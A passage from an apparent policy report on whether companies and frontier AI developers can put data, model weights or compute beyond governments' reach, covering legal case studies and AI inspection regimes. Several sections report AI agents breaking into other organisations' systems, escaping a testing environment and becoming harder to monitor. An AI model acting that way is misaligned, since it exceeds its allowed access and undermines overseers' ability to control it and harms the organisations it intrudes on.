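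The idea had some legal basis. In 1968, an English court had ruled that it could not try the Bates family on firearms charges because the platform stood outside British waters, which then extended three miles. Britain extended its waters to 12 miles in 1987, putting the platform inside them. It has never recognised Sealand as a state, but it has mostly left the platform alone.

HavenCo attracted few customers, mainly gambling sites. A gambling company with its server on Sealand still had owners, staff and bank accounts elsewhere, where a government could reach them. Grimmelmann argued that a government that can reach the customer has no reason to care where the data is (quoted by Slashdot user Fluffeh in *The Fall of Data Haven Sealand*).

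HavenCo was also vulnerable to its host. When Sealand "nationalised" the company in 2003, the founders had no independent court in which to challenge the Bates family. Grimmelmann concluded that HavenCo failed "not from too much law, but too little", according to Social Media Collective's *Why data havens don't work* (2012). A company needs somebody to enforce its contracts and protect its equipment, and a platform with fewer than ten inhabitants could do neither. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (2011), he wrote that HavenCo had taken law for granted while trying to undermine it.

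Britain never had much reason to raid HavenCo, so we can't tell whether it would have tolerated a successful data haven. But HavenCo's fate counts against placing anything valuable in a very weak state, because the host may be too small to defend a company against other governments but strong enough to take the company's property.

### Lavabit's encryption key

Lavabit was an email service that Ladar Levison ran from Texas, and it never claimed to be outside American law. It encrypted paying customers' stored messages so that Levison could not read them without the customers' passwords. In the summer of 2013, the US government wanted data on a single user, allegedly Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents about American surveillance.

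The government demanded the key that protected the connections between Lavabit and all its users, so handing it over would have exposed about 400,000 people besides the one under investigation. Levison offered to collect that user's data himself for $3,500, but the government refused.

On 1 August, a judge told Levison to provide the key by the next day. He delivered it as an 11-page printout in tiny type (Rosenzweig, 2014, *Fourth Circuit Decision in Lavabit*). The government asked for an electronic copy, and on 5 August the judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day. Levison handed over a disk with the keys on 7 August and shut Lavabit down the same day, according to a case summary from the University of Michigan Law School. The shutdown meant that no new messages would pass through the service, even though the government now had the keys.

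An appeals court upheld the contempt finding against Lavabit in April 2014. It didn't decide whether the law requires a provider to disclose its encryption keys, because Lavabit hadn't properly raised the point in the lower court, according to Stanford Law School's *Fourth Circuit upholds contempt against Lavabit*. The case is therefore weak evidence about the law on keys, but it shows how quickly a court can get a key from someone who lives in its territory, whereas Russia demanded Telegram's keys for years without success.

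### Proton and the Swiss authorities

Proton, a Swiss email provider, encrypts users' messages so that it can't read them. In 2021, French police investigating a climate activist asked the Swiss government for help through Europol, the EU's police agency. The Swiss authorities then ordered Proton to record the IP address the activist used to log in, according to The Record's *ProtonMail forced to collect an activist's IP address in police investigation*.

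Proton said in its public statement that it doesn't record IP addresses by default but must do so if it receives a Swiss order for a specific account. It also said it couldn't appeal the order in this case. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code forbids it to give data directly to foreign governments, so it answers only Swiss authorities. The article works as a blocking law, but its only effect on the French police was that they had to go through Switzerland.

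Telegram claims that a government needs several court orders to obtain users' data. Similarly, Proton said that three authorities in two countries had to approve the request in this case. Needing several approvals may deter a police force with a weak case, but all three authorities approved this request, which concerned an activist whom the police wanted for squatting. Proton said it was deeply concerned and called the prosecution very aggressive. It also pointed out that any company has to comply with the law unless it is based "15 miles offshore in international waters".

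The police did not get the activist's messages, because Proton couldn't decrypt them. Proton argues that the police probably wanted the messages, since they already knew who the activist was and where he or she lived. The Record instead reports that the French police had asked for help identifying the owner of the email address. If that was their main aim, an IP address could have been very useful.

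The FBI later benefited from the same procedure while investigating an anonymous account linked to protests against a police training centre in Atlanta. 404 Media's *Proton Mail Helped FBI Unmask Anonymous ‘Stop Cop City’ Protester* reports that Proton gave the Swiss authorities payment data for the account. They passed the data to the FBI, which used it to identify the person allegedly behind the account.

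Proton has also benefited from being Swiss. In October 2021, it won a court ruling that email services are not telecommunications providers, which exempted it from Swiss data retention rules. But a host country can change its law, and in July 2025 Proton said it was moving most of its physical infrastructure out of Switzerland because of the government's proposed surveillance rules. It started by placing the servers for Lumo, its AI assistant, in Germany, and was also developing facilities in Norway, according to TechRadar's *Is Proton leaving Switzerland?*. Proton later told CyberInsider that only some of the infrastructure would move and that its headquarters would stay in Geneva.

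The Swiss reform was still being challenged in February 2026, when a letter published in Statewatch's *Swiss government urged to rethink mass telecoms surveillance plan* argued that it was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. *Switzerland juggles fighting crime against threat to tech-privacy industry* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the dispute over police needs and the privacy industry was continuing in September.

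Moving the servers would probably not free Proton from new Swiss rules while its managers stayed in Geneva. But it would make it easier to move the whole company later, and the threat of losing a well-known employer may give Proton some influence over the reform.

### The server in Amsterdam

Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective, had provided free email and web hosting to left-wing activists since 2001. On 26 August 2026, the US State Department designated it a global terrorist entity, alleging that it had supplied services to violent antifa cells and other extremist groups. The collective rejected this and said it provided tools for digital self-defence.

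The Italian hosting collective Autistici/Inventati lost the means to operate within a week of a US terrorist designation. PayPal suspended its account on 27 August, and the registry for .org addresses disabled its domain the next day. On 1 September its Italian bank, Banca Etica, froze its account, although the bank had publicly criticised the designation. The Italian interior ministry said it had no obligation to apply American sanctions. Eleven days after the designation, the collective announced it would close, ending about 16,000 mailboxes and 10,000 blogs, according to The Next Web's *Italian hosting collective Autistici/Inventati is shutting down after a US terrorist designation*.

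Of the three firms, only the bank was a non-American company that responded to American pressure. PayPal and the .org registry are based in the United States, although The Next Web describes all three as non-American. The bank had no American order to obey, but foreign banks that deal with a designated organisation risk sanctions themselves.

On 13 October, Amsterdam police collected one of the collective's last servers from a data centre at the request of the US authorities. A police spokesperson told the Dutch newspaper NRC that a copy would go "straight to America" and said of such requests, "You simply carry that out." The collective had already wiped its other servers around Europe. A person involved in closing it down said the seized server was encrypted and contained nothing that could harm its users (de Koning, 2026, *Amsterdam police seize server belonging to leftist internet service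 provider A/I*). Monroy (2026, *Why has the US seized Autistici/Inventati servers in Amsterdam?*) thought the collective had probably deleted and overwritten the data. Neither account proves the copy is useless to the US authorities.

The request relied on a legal assistance treaty that the United States and the Netherlands signed in 1981, which covers offences punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries. Nobody suspects the collective of a crime in the Netherlands or Italy, according to Vrij Nederland's *Hoe onze politie handlanger werd van Trump* (2026). The seizure could still be lawful, because conduct can count as a crime in both countries even if only one is investigating it. Gore-Langton reported in *Police quietly seize left-wing activist server for US government* (2026) that the prosecution service made no official statement at the time and that a trade association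 of Dutch cloud companies demanded an explanation.

The collective has asked the Amsterdam court to declare the seizure unlawful and have the copy destroyed. It argues that it never had a chance to defend itself against the sanctions, that handing over a whole server is disproportionate, and that the seizure will discourage free speech. The court has scheduled a hearing for 9 December 2026 (Waag Futurelab, *Autistici/Inventati dient klaagschrift in bij rechtbank na inbeslagename server*, 2026). Members of parliament have also questioned the justice minister, who told them on 6 November that he was still waiting for some of the information he needed to answer (Van Weel, *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van de leden Teunissen en Dobbe over de inbeslagname*, 2026).

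Keeping a server in the Netherlands gave the collective little protection from the United States, because the Dutch police were willing to help. Any protection its users had came from encryption and the decision to delete data. The VPN company Windscribe gave a similar account of an earlier Dutch seizure, in February 2026. It said its server ran from temporary memory, so the authorities would find only a standard operating system on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch authorities allegedly seize VPN server without a warrant* (2026).

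### A company without a headquarters

For years, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance avoided naming a home country. Changpeng Zhao founded it in China in 2017 and soon moved it abroad. People associated it with Malta until February 2020, when the Maltese regulator said it had never authorised the company. Zhao then argued that Binance didn't need a headquarters. The US derivatives regulator later quoted internal messages in which he said the exchange avoided settling in any country so that it could keep countries "clean" of legal violations.

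US prosecutors could pursue Binance despite its claims to be out of reach, because it had many American customers. Binance said publicly that it blocked them while working to keep the most valuable ones. The US Justice Department also found that Binance's system had matched about $900 million of trades between American users and users in Iran, which US sanctions prohibit.

In November 2023, Binance's Cayman Islands company pleaded guilty to breaking money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to plead guilty himself. He resigned and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

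The settlement also required Binance to accept outside monitors and to give the US Treasury access to its books, records and systems for five years. This goes well beyond a data request and resembles the continuing access that an inspector of AI models would need. Binance accepted these terms because the alternative was a criminal trial and years of difficulty dealing with banks and business partners, which even a company without a headquarters needs.

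### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, has collected tens of billions of photographs of faces from the internet. Police give it a picture, and its software finds matching photographs and the web pages where they appeared. European regulators consider this illegal because the people in the photographs never agreed to it.

| Regulator | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
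| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for failing to comply | 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

Clearview's fines in euros total nearly €96 million, and no regulator is publicly known to have collected any of it. In response to the Dutch decision, Clearview said that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and did nothing there that would subject it to European data protection law. It also called the fine unenforceable. That may be true in practice, since Clearview has no known assets in Europe to seize and American courts don't normally collect penalties for foreign governments.

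Clearview's legal argument is weaker. EU data protection law covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, even if they sell nothing there, and Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU. In October 2023, a British tribunal cancelled the UK fine because Clearview's customers were foreign police forces, whose work it considered outside the scope of the law. The data protection regulator appealed, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal decided that the law did apply to Clearview, because a private company can't claim the exemption that foreign states have for their own activities. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal for the remaining issues. The ruling gave the regulator jurisdiction but no new way to collect money from Clearview.

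European regulators can still act against Clearview's customers. In 2021, the Swedish data protection authority fined the country's police for using the software, and the Dutch regulator has warned that any Dutch organisation using it can expect a heavy fine. Clearview has therefore kept its money but can no longer sell openly to European police forces. The Dutch regulator has also said it is examining whether it can hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. A director who faced a personal penalty might have to avoid travelling to the Netherlands.

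Clearview had a harder time at home in the United States, where people whose faces it had collected sued it under laws including an Illinois statute on biometric data. It didn't have enough cash to settle, so it offered them a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. A federal judge in Chicago approved the settlement in March 2025.

### DeepSeek in Italy

The Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released a powerful AI model and a free chatbot app. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority gave two DeepSeek companies 20 days to explain what personal data they collected, whether they stored it in China and what information they had used to train the model.

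DeepSeek replied almost at once. According to the authority, the companies said they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The authority called this "completely insufficient", because Italians were already using the service. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the day before, though some people could still use the website.

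Italy's order against DeepSeek had no end date, and the authority that issued it doesn't appear to have lifted it or received satisfactory answers to its questions. Italy could restrict DeepSeek's service, but it could not make a company in Hangzhou explain its training data. People in Italy could still download the model's published weights or use the model through other companies.

DeepSeek was more accommodating with other regulators. In South Korea, it admitted that it had paid too little attention to local privacy law, appointed a representative and suspended downloads in February 2025. The app returned in April after DeepSeek made changes. It also cooperated with another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which was investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its chatbot could make things up. DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, and the authority closed the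 case without a fine.

One possible reason is that these authorities asked for less than the Italian data protection authority did. DeepSeek could add a warning or rewrite its privacy policy without revealing much about how it had built the model. The Italian authority wanted to know about the training data, which would have been harder to disclose and perhaps harder to defend.

### What decided each case

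| Company | Claim | Demand | Result | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HavenCo | Servers on Sealand were beyond other countries' law | None that tested the claim | Business failed | Few customers and no protection from its host |
| Lavabit | Could not read customers' stored email | Key to the whole service | Gave up the key and closed | Owner lived in the United States |
| Proton | Answered only to Swiss law and could not read messages | IP address and payment data | Complied, without messages | Swiss authorities helped foreign police |
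| Autistici/Inventati | Lawful Italian host outside US control | Contents of a server | Closed; police copied the server | Banks and suppliers feared sanctions; Dutch police helped |
| Binance | Had no headquarters | Compliance with US financial law | $4.3 billion and outside monitors | American customers and need for banks |
| Clearview AI | European law did not apply | Fines and deletion of data | No fine known to be collected | No assets in Europe |
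| DeepSeek | European law did not apply | Answers about personal data and training | Refused; lost its app in Italy | No staff or assets that Italy could reach |

The companies with the best protection were those that couldn't produce the data. Proton gave the authorities an activist's IP address but could not hand over the activist's messages, and this would have been the same if its servers had been in Germany. By contrast, the Dutch police could copy a foreign organisation's server as easily as a local one.

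Not having data protects users only if the company also can't start collecting it. Proton didn't hold the French activist's IP address when the order arrived, but it could start recording it. At Lavabit, Levison couldn't read stored messages, but he had a connection key that would expose new ones, so the government demanded the key.

A company without local assets can leave a fine unpaid, as Clearview has done, but it will often lose the local market. Losing Italian users cost DeepSeek little immediate income because its app was free. Binance had more to lose because it earned large fees from American traders and needed the international banking system.

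Autistici/Inventati is an exception to this pattern. It had no business in the United States and didn't want American money, but it closed faster under American pressure than any other organisation in the table except Lavabit. It depended on a few suppliers that had much more to lose than it did. A government that can threaten a company's bank or domain registry may not need any power over the company. Few governments can do this as effectively as the United States, because so many banks need access to dollars.

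Zhao doesn't fit either. He lived in a country that was unlikely to extradite him, as Durov does now, but he still chose to face an American court. He had a business worth many billions of dollars to save, and his lawyers could negotiate the terms in advance. A founder with less to save might have stayed in Dubai.

### Refusals that leave no record

These seven cases are a biased sample because each ended in a public order, a court ruling or a collapse. If a police force in a small country writes to a foreign company about a fraud, gets no answer and drops the case, the company has stayed out of reach, but nobody publishes a judgment or a press release about it. If this happens often, offshore companies do better than the table suggests.

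Quiet compliance is just as hard to see. The Lavabit proceedings were secret at first, and the French request to Proton became known only after activists in Paris published details. Companies that promise privacy have little reason to publicize how often they hand over data.

Proton says it fought 1,038 orders in 2022 alone. Hardly any of those disputes became public, which gives some idea of how many cases are missing from the public record.

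## What can governments demand to see from a frontier developer?

DeepSeek could refuse to answer the Italian data protection authority and lose little more than its app in Italy. But the authority was enforcing a privacy law, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Governments now have, or are debating, rules about the models themselves. These rules differ most in how much access to a model they give an examiner.

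In a paper review, officials read the developer's own documents. In remote testing, examiners send the model questions over the internet and read its replies, much as a customer does. With weight-level access, they can also run the model without its usual safeguards, alter it and study its internal workings. On a site visit, they go to the developer's offices or data centre, where they can question staff and notice things that nobody has mentioned.

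### Who has to answer under the EU's AI Act

According to the European Commission's guidance, the EU's AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are established. General-purpose models, such as those behind today's chatbots, can do many kinds of tasks. If a developer registers in the Cayman Islands, trains its model in Texas and sells access to it in Germany, the Act covers it because of the German sales.

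The Act's heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those powerful enough to cause harm across the EU. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can change that threshold and add other models because of their capabilities, number of users or access to tools. According to the Commission's list of common questions, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so officials may hear of a model before the public does.

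Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before it puts a general-purpose model on the EU market (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative must check that the developer has drawn up its technical documentation and keep a copy available to the authorities for ten years (The Art of Service, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*). If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Commission why. Developers that publish their weights under a free licence don't need a representative unless the model has systemic risk.

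An AI developer's representative in the EU has to hold a copy of the technical file, which is probably what a regulator would want first. Storing the original on a server abroad therefore doesn't keep the file from the Commission. Telegram's EU representatives, by contrast, have no duty to keep its users' data.

### From documents to the model

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under *Article 91* (European Commission online edition), it can ask a developer for its technical documentation and any other information needed to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. The Commission has to explain the purpose of its request and set a deadline, but it doesn't have to suspect a crime or get a court order. A lawyer may answer for the developer, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

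The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if those documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must consult the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states, before an evaluation. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition, lets the Commission request access through an API, which allows software to send questions to the model, or by other technical means, including access to the source code.

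The Act's wording left it unclear how deep this access could go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) answers that in detail, and it has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
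- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have

The developer can't impose technical limits that seriously obstruct the evaluation, and the Commission can specify a required connection speed. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging of the examiners' activity. Otherwise the developer could see which questions they asked and perhaps prepare its next model for those questions.

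The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission makes the choice. OpenAI had far more control than this over the outside investigation of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

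These rules do not mention visits to a developer's premises, although EU law on large online platforms gives the Commission the power to inspect premises. The AI Act as first adopted may still allow such visits, because it gave the AI Office the powers of a product safety authority over systems that a developer builds on its own model, and such authorities can enter business premises. But EU officials could not enter a data centre in Texas without American consent.

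Examiners don't need to travel to Texas to evaluate a model whose weights are stored there. The developer can give them remote access, as Telegram could retrieve data from Singapore for the Delhi court. The location of the weights may affect the speed of the connection, but not whether the Commission can ask for access.

### What refusal costs in the EU

Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, a developer that withholds documents or access, or gives false or incomplete information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could therefore owe up to 600 million. The 15 million limit applies when turnover is below 500 million euros, even if the company is new and has no sales.

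The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before it decides on a fine. It can act sooner where it sees an urgent risk of serious damage. If the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the rules, the Commission can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

For a foreign developer, being shut out of Europe could matter more than the fine. European regulators have failed for years to collect from Clearview, but they can shut a product out of Europe without collecting anything. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A recall would work well on a model that runs in the developer's data centres, but much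 less well on published weights, which people could already have copied.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, recalls a very cooperative relationship with the regulator before the requests.

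Brussels sent its first requests under the AI Act to more than 30 developers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some concerned the security and risks of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had not joined earlier voluntary talks or published summaries of their training data.

The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. These included the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that appears in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

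By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. Its spokesperson, cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, said it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

All of this is document review. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fines or any evaluations with access to a model. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to make full use of the Act, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims such as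 those about compute use and test results.

Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and under Article 92 officials are often expected to try documents first. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, so it may be preparing to go beyond documents. The Commission has not yet shown that it has the staff and equipment to examine a frontier model's weights, even if a developer hands them over willingly.

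Legal experts also dispute whether the Act covers the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties depend on placing a model on the market, while OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment. The Act's preamble also excludes some models that a company uses only internally. A developer might therefore keep its most dangerous model outside the Act by not releasing it, without changing its domicile. The duty to notify the Commission during development would still give officials some warning.

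### What the EU's amendments changed

In 2026 the EU amended the Act with a package called the AI Omnibus, which delayed many rules but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The delayed rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that helps employers choose staff, and will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The package also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

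A separate transition period, set before the Omnibus, still protects older models. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the Commission must wait until August 2027 to enforce the rules against models that were on the market before August 2025. Developers replace their models so often that few of the most capable ones can benefit.

### California and New York

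California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute think tank. The institute considers mandatory transparency the right first step because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that pass its computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The EU's market test may not cover such internal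 use.

SB 53 gives no official a right to test a model or enter a developer's premises. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill. The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer breaks its own published framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But officials who can't examine the model may have trouble spotting a false statement. They depend partly on employees, whom the law protects if they report serious dangers. The Attorney General can also issue subpoenas in an investigation under the office's general powers, and these might produce internal test results.

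New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it targets the largest developers, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let state officials see a developer's safety protocol with most redactions removed, though this is still a review of documents.

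A company's place of registration has little bearing on whether California's or New York's AI law covers it. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies headquartered in San Francisco, and they are still subject to Californian law. SB 53 defines a covered developer by its training runs and revenue. It doesn't specify what ties to California a developer must have, so whether it covers a foreign company would depend on the constitutional limits on a state's power over outsiders. The RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, covered models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A developer could therefore have come under that version by training a model in a New York data centre or by serving customers there.

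### The White House accord

Congress has not passed a law that lets a federal agency inspect frontier models for dangerous capabilities. President Biden used a 1950 defence law to make developers report large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Federal Trade Commission can still order companies to answer questions about their business without first accusing them of an offence. In September 2025 it used this power on companies that offer chatbots as companions, including OpenAI and Meta. The agency deals with consumer protection and competition, so its questions may have little to do with risks such as biological weapons.

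The Trump administration has relied on agreement instead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the president on model controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary but "morally binding" (Free Press Journal, *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, 2026).

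The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce how they plan to put controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The controls should stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

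As Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), the auditors have no set deadline for finishing their work. The published timeline also doesn't specify what they may see. Each company hires its own auditors, and it could meet the December deadline whether it lets them examine its weights or only gives them a folder of documents.

A company that misses these dates faces no legal penalty, but breaking a promise to a president is risky. The signatories have reasons to stay on good terms with the US government, which buys their products and decides where they can sell advanced chips. A developer outside the United States without those interests would have less reason to sign. DeepSeek, for example, has not signed.

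### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three proposals to replace these promises with legal duties. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would examine models | What it would add |
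|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before a developer can release a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to continuous inspection. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as public use, so a developer couldn't avoid the tests by keeping a model to itself. Evaluators would also have regular contact with the people who build the model, which no remote connection provides. The proposal is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to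 halt a model almost immediately.

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute would still matter, because developers could challenge licensing decisions in court and a later president couldn't simply abandon the practice.

The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as an attempt to avoid a patchwork of state laws by setting one national standard, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the other two bills. If any of the three passes, a developer may have to satisfy both California and the federal regulator.

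### Britain's tests by agreement

Britain has a great deal of experience testing AI models but gave its testers no power to compel anyone. The government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute, within a government department rather than as a regulator with statutory powers. Developers have let it test models under voluntary agreements, sometimes before release. In 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

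A developer has reasons to agree. The institute employs specialists in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and can draw on government knowledge that a company may not have. The arrangement also gives the developer a say in which version of the model the institute receives, for how long, and with which safeguards removed. A developer that refuses breaks no law on AI testing, though it may have to explain the refusal to ministers.

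The British government promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Other British regulators have compulsory powers. The data protection regulator, for example, can demand information and, with a judge's warrant, search premises in the country. But it can use those powers only to enforce data protection law, so it could examine how a developer used people's photographs, but not whether its model helps with a cyberattack.

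### Filing and inspection in China

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator before launch.

The 2023 rules also let the authorities inspect a service. The company must then explain the source and size of its training data, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. It must also provide the technical help and data that officials need. This wording is broad enough to cover testing and perhaps access to the weights, though the rules don't list levels of access, unlike the EU's implementing regulation.

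Officials can order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation. The regulator can ask other agencies to block services from abroad. The rules exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so their reach over models that stay in the laboratory is limited in much the same way as the EU's. They differ from the EU's rules in purpose, since much of the assessment concerns political content. A model could pass it and still be dangerous in other ways.

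### Which of these powers depend on domicile?

The table groups the arrangements by what makes them apply to a developer. It omits the bills in Congress because they are not yet law.

| Trigger | Arrangement | Closest access available | Consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | EU AI Act | Weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Fine; loss of the EU market |
| Market | China's 2023 rules | Explanations, data and technical help | Suspension or blocking |
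| Market, place of business or compute | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Documents | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Place of business or other ties to the state | SB 53 | Documents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Consent | White House accord | Whatever the company allows its auditor | Political, not legal |
| Consent | UK AI Security Institute | Whatever the company agrees to | Political, not legal |

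None of these arrangements depends on domicile alone. If a San Francisco developer moved its registration to the British Virgin Islands and changed nothing else, it would still have to answer the EU's demands, and China's too if it offered a chatbot there. Its offices, managers and staff would still be in California. The developer already has the right to refuse the British institute, so the move would not change that.

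Changing where a developer is registered could matter in other ways. A French developer that left the EU would have to appoint a representative there, as American developers already must. It would owe the Commission the same documents as before, but the Commission would find it harder to collect a fine if the company had no European assets. SB 53 and similar state laws would be harder to apply if a developer also moved its managers and engineers out of the United States, particularly if it gave up its American customers too. That would cost much more than changing the registration alone.

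The location of compute matters little in these laws. The regulators with the closest access to models ask the developer for that access, and a company can let an examiner connect remotely to chips in another country. Location still matters in some cases. The RAISE Act may cover a model because it runs in New York, police anywhere can search a data centre on their own territory with the right warrant, and the United States controls exports of advanced chips.

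A developer that left the EU market to escape the EU's powers would also have to keep its model out of other companies' European products. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product there anyway can become responsible as the model's provider. That company might not hold the weights and might know little about the training, so the Commission could order the product off the market and still learn almost nothing about how the model works.

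## Can compute and model weights be moved out of reach?

The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights wherever the developer keeps them, but it can enforce the demand only if the developer has something to lose in Europe. A developer that wanted to avoid such demands might try to keep the weights in a country whose government would refuse to help the Commission. The developer could copy the weights to another continent in less than an hour. Compute is much harder to move because a large site takes a year or more to build and can use as much electricity as a city.

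### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with a trillion weights, stored in the common format of two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Sending that file over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about 27 minutes. The file would also fit on a portable drive.

To continue the training elsewhere, the developer would also need to copy the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every weight. The total might then be about 14 terabytes, which would take just over three hours to transfer on the same line.

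Developers deliberately make it harder to transfer model weights over a network, since a thief could use the same connection. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its most closely guarded weights. These limits stop intruders and individual employees, but the company's managers can lift them.

An American court could still demand a foreign copy of the weights if the developer's staff can download it. To put the weights out of reach, the developer would also have to delete its domestic copies and give up its own access from the United States, and few companies could run a product under those conditions.

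A copy also needs machines to run on. Just holding 2 terabytes in memory takes 25 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. A small firm could rent that many, enough to serve a limited number of people or let an examiner test the model. Training the next model, or serving hundreds of millions of customers, takes far more chips.

### What a leading site takes to build

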